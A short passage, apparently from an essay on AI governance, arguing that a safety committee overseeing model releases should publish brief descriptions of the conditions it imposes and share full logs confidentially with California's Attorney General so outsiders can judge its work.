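If the public judged the committee by its annual count of interventions, members would have an incentive to attach trivial conditions to safe releases. Publishing a short description of each condition, such as "further tests of the model's behaviour when it has internet access", would make trivial ones easier to spot. The committee could give the full log in confidence to California's Attorney General.

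When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the risks. He may well be right, but outsiders can't verify this until the committee publishes evidence.
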